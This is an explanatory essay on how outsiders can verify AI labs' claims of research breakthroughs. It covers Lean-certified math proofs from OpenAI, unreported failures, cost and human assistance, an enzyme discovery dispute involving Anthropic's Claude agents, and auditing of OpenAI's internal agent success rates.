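Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which can be easy. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including one that rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) observed in *On mass-produced math* that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's main library, which leaves little room for a trick. But four days after the release, nobody had confirmed this match for the whole collection.

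A paper may also claim more than Lean has checked. Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December concern the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, but the papers also claim infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but people will have to check the larger claim themselves until someone formalizes its proof in Lean.

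Outsiders can check only what they have access to. When OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, Scientific American reported the company's statement that Lean had certified the proof, which "all but guarantees its correctness". But The Next Web noted that OpenAI had made the announcement on a press call without publishing the proof. Two mathematicians working on related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already posted papers with Lean files that anyone could run. For a short time, readers could verify these less famous results but had to rely on OpenAI's word for the Navier–Stokes result.

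### The problems a model did not solve

Readers of a proof still can't see which other problems the model failed to solve, and Terence Tao's complaint about unreported failures fit OpenAI's early releases well. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry while the company was testing it on "a collection of Erdős problems". The company told readers about the one the model solved. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described its ten results as a selection.

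The October release was better. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was publishing statistics on attempted problems, along with estimates of computing and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues used these to work out that the model had been given about 4,000 problems. Its success rate depends on what readers count as a success:

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
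|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

All three rates are remarkable for problems that mathematicians had not solved. The third is the safest minimum, although some of the certified results may cover only special cases. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

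An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The later list may have been much harder, so the model had not necessarily become worse. "Open problems" could include anything from a minor question few people had tried to a famous one that experts had failed to solve for decades.

### Cost and human help

Two equally valid proofs can differ greatly in cost, and a mathematician could not tell from reading them which one an ordinary user could afford to produce. OpenAI said that the average result in its October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly valued at between $100 and $1,000. For Navier–Stokes, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported about 10,000 agents at work and a cost in the "millions of dollars", which is at least a thousand times as much.

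The difference matters for judging how hard a result is to reproduce, as well as its quality. If the result takes only a good model and three hours, a rival can reproduce it soon after it has a comparable model, but if it takes 10,000 agents running for more than three days, only a few companies could attempt it.

Readers also cannot tell from a proof how much people helped. According to Axios, OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denied his account. The proof is correct either way, but finding a method independently is a greater achievement than completing one that somebody else has pointed out.

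OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its prompts and the model's full record of attempts. For the October release, it published prompts for only ten of the proofs. The computer scientist Henry Yuen looked at the reasoning document for one result, a proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that the proof was correct because OpenAI had a Lean version, but found the document "interesting but opaque". A month earlier, he had tried the problem with GPT-5.5 and made little progress. His comparison is informal, but he knew the problem well enough to judge both attempts, which most people could not do.

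### Problems set by outsiders

Outsiders can set the test problems so that a developer does not choose its own. The First Proof exercise, in February 2026, consisted of ten research problems from leading mathematicians, who had solved them but not published the solutions, so a model could not have copied the answers from its training data. *Our First Proof submissions* reports that OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and estimated that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of them in a week.

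OpenAI first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but accepted that it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary. It still considered at least five of its answers to the ten problems likely to be correct. That is a far more useful result than five proofs from a list of unknown length. The correction also shows why outsiders should mark the answers, since OpenAI had believed a plausible but faulty argument from its own model.

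OpenAI still ran the model itself. The company disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying approaches that looked promising, and that for some problems they had submitted the best of a few attempts. The exercise therefore measured what the model and OpenAI's staff could do together in a short time. To measure the model alone, the organisers would need to run it themselves or watch someone at OpenAI run it under agreed rules.

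### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

The question of human help is harder to settle in biology, which has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

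Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, according to The New York Times, that it did not train Claude on transcripts of users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

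Other biologists can study the enzyme, but that won't resolve this disagreement. If scientists at Anthropic told the agents which family of enzymes to look for and which results to pursue, the discovery shows that Claude is a fast and capable assistant. If they gave only a general instruction, it shows that Claude can choose a promising line of research. An outside tester could find out which happened by reading the prompts and the record of the search, without seeing anything else that Anthropic wants to keep private.

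### A success rate from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The rate in March was 23%.

If OpenAI had instead described 46 impressive tasks that its agents had completed, readers could not have told whether the agents had failed at 54 others or at 5,400. With the success rate, readers can expect the agents to finish four or five of every ten similar tasks. They can also see change over time and weaknesses that a company would be unlikely to showcase. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

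The words "without human help" are important. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. If agents finished 60% of such tasks and people helped with just over half of those, a company could truthfully advertise a 60% success rate, although the agents finished fewer than 30% alone.

Outsiders still can't check the 46%. OpenAI's staff decided which tasks to hand over, and somebody had to judge how long each would take a person and whether the agent had finished it. The mix of tasks can also change the figure. If monitoring and serving code were the only kinds of task, and monitoring made up 39% of them, the overall rate would be 46%. If staff then raised monitoring's share to 60%, the rate would rise to about 57% without any improvement in the model. OpenAI should therefore report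 the mix each time, or measure progress on a fixed set of tasks.

A completion rate is also a poor measure of how much research gets done. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* made this point about OpenAI's September figures, which showed agents running for much longer and researchers starting more experiments. More experiments do not always lead to more discoveries. The company had also acquired much more computing power in that time, so it was hard to know how much of the increase the agents caused.

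A tester with access to OpenAI's records could check the completion rate without revealing any confidential task. It would draw 400 tasks at random from one month's log and ask specialists outside OpenAI to judge the time estimates and the results. This sample would give the rate to within about five percentage points. The tester would publish the rate, the mix of tasks and the marking rules, which would be of little use to competitors. It would also have to make sure that the log includes tasks that staff abandoned, because omitting them would make the agents look more reliable than they are.
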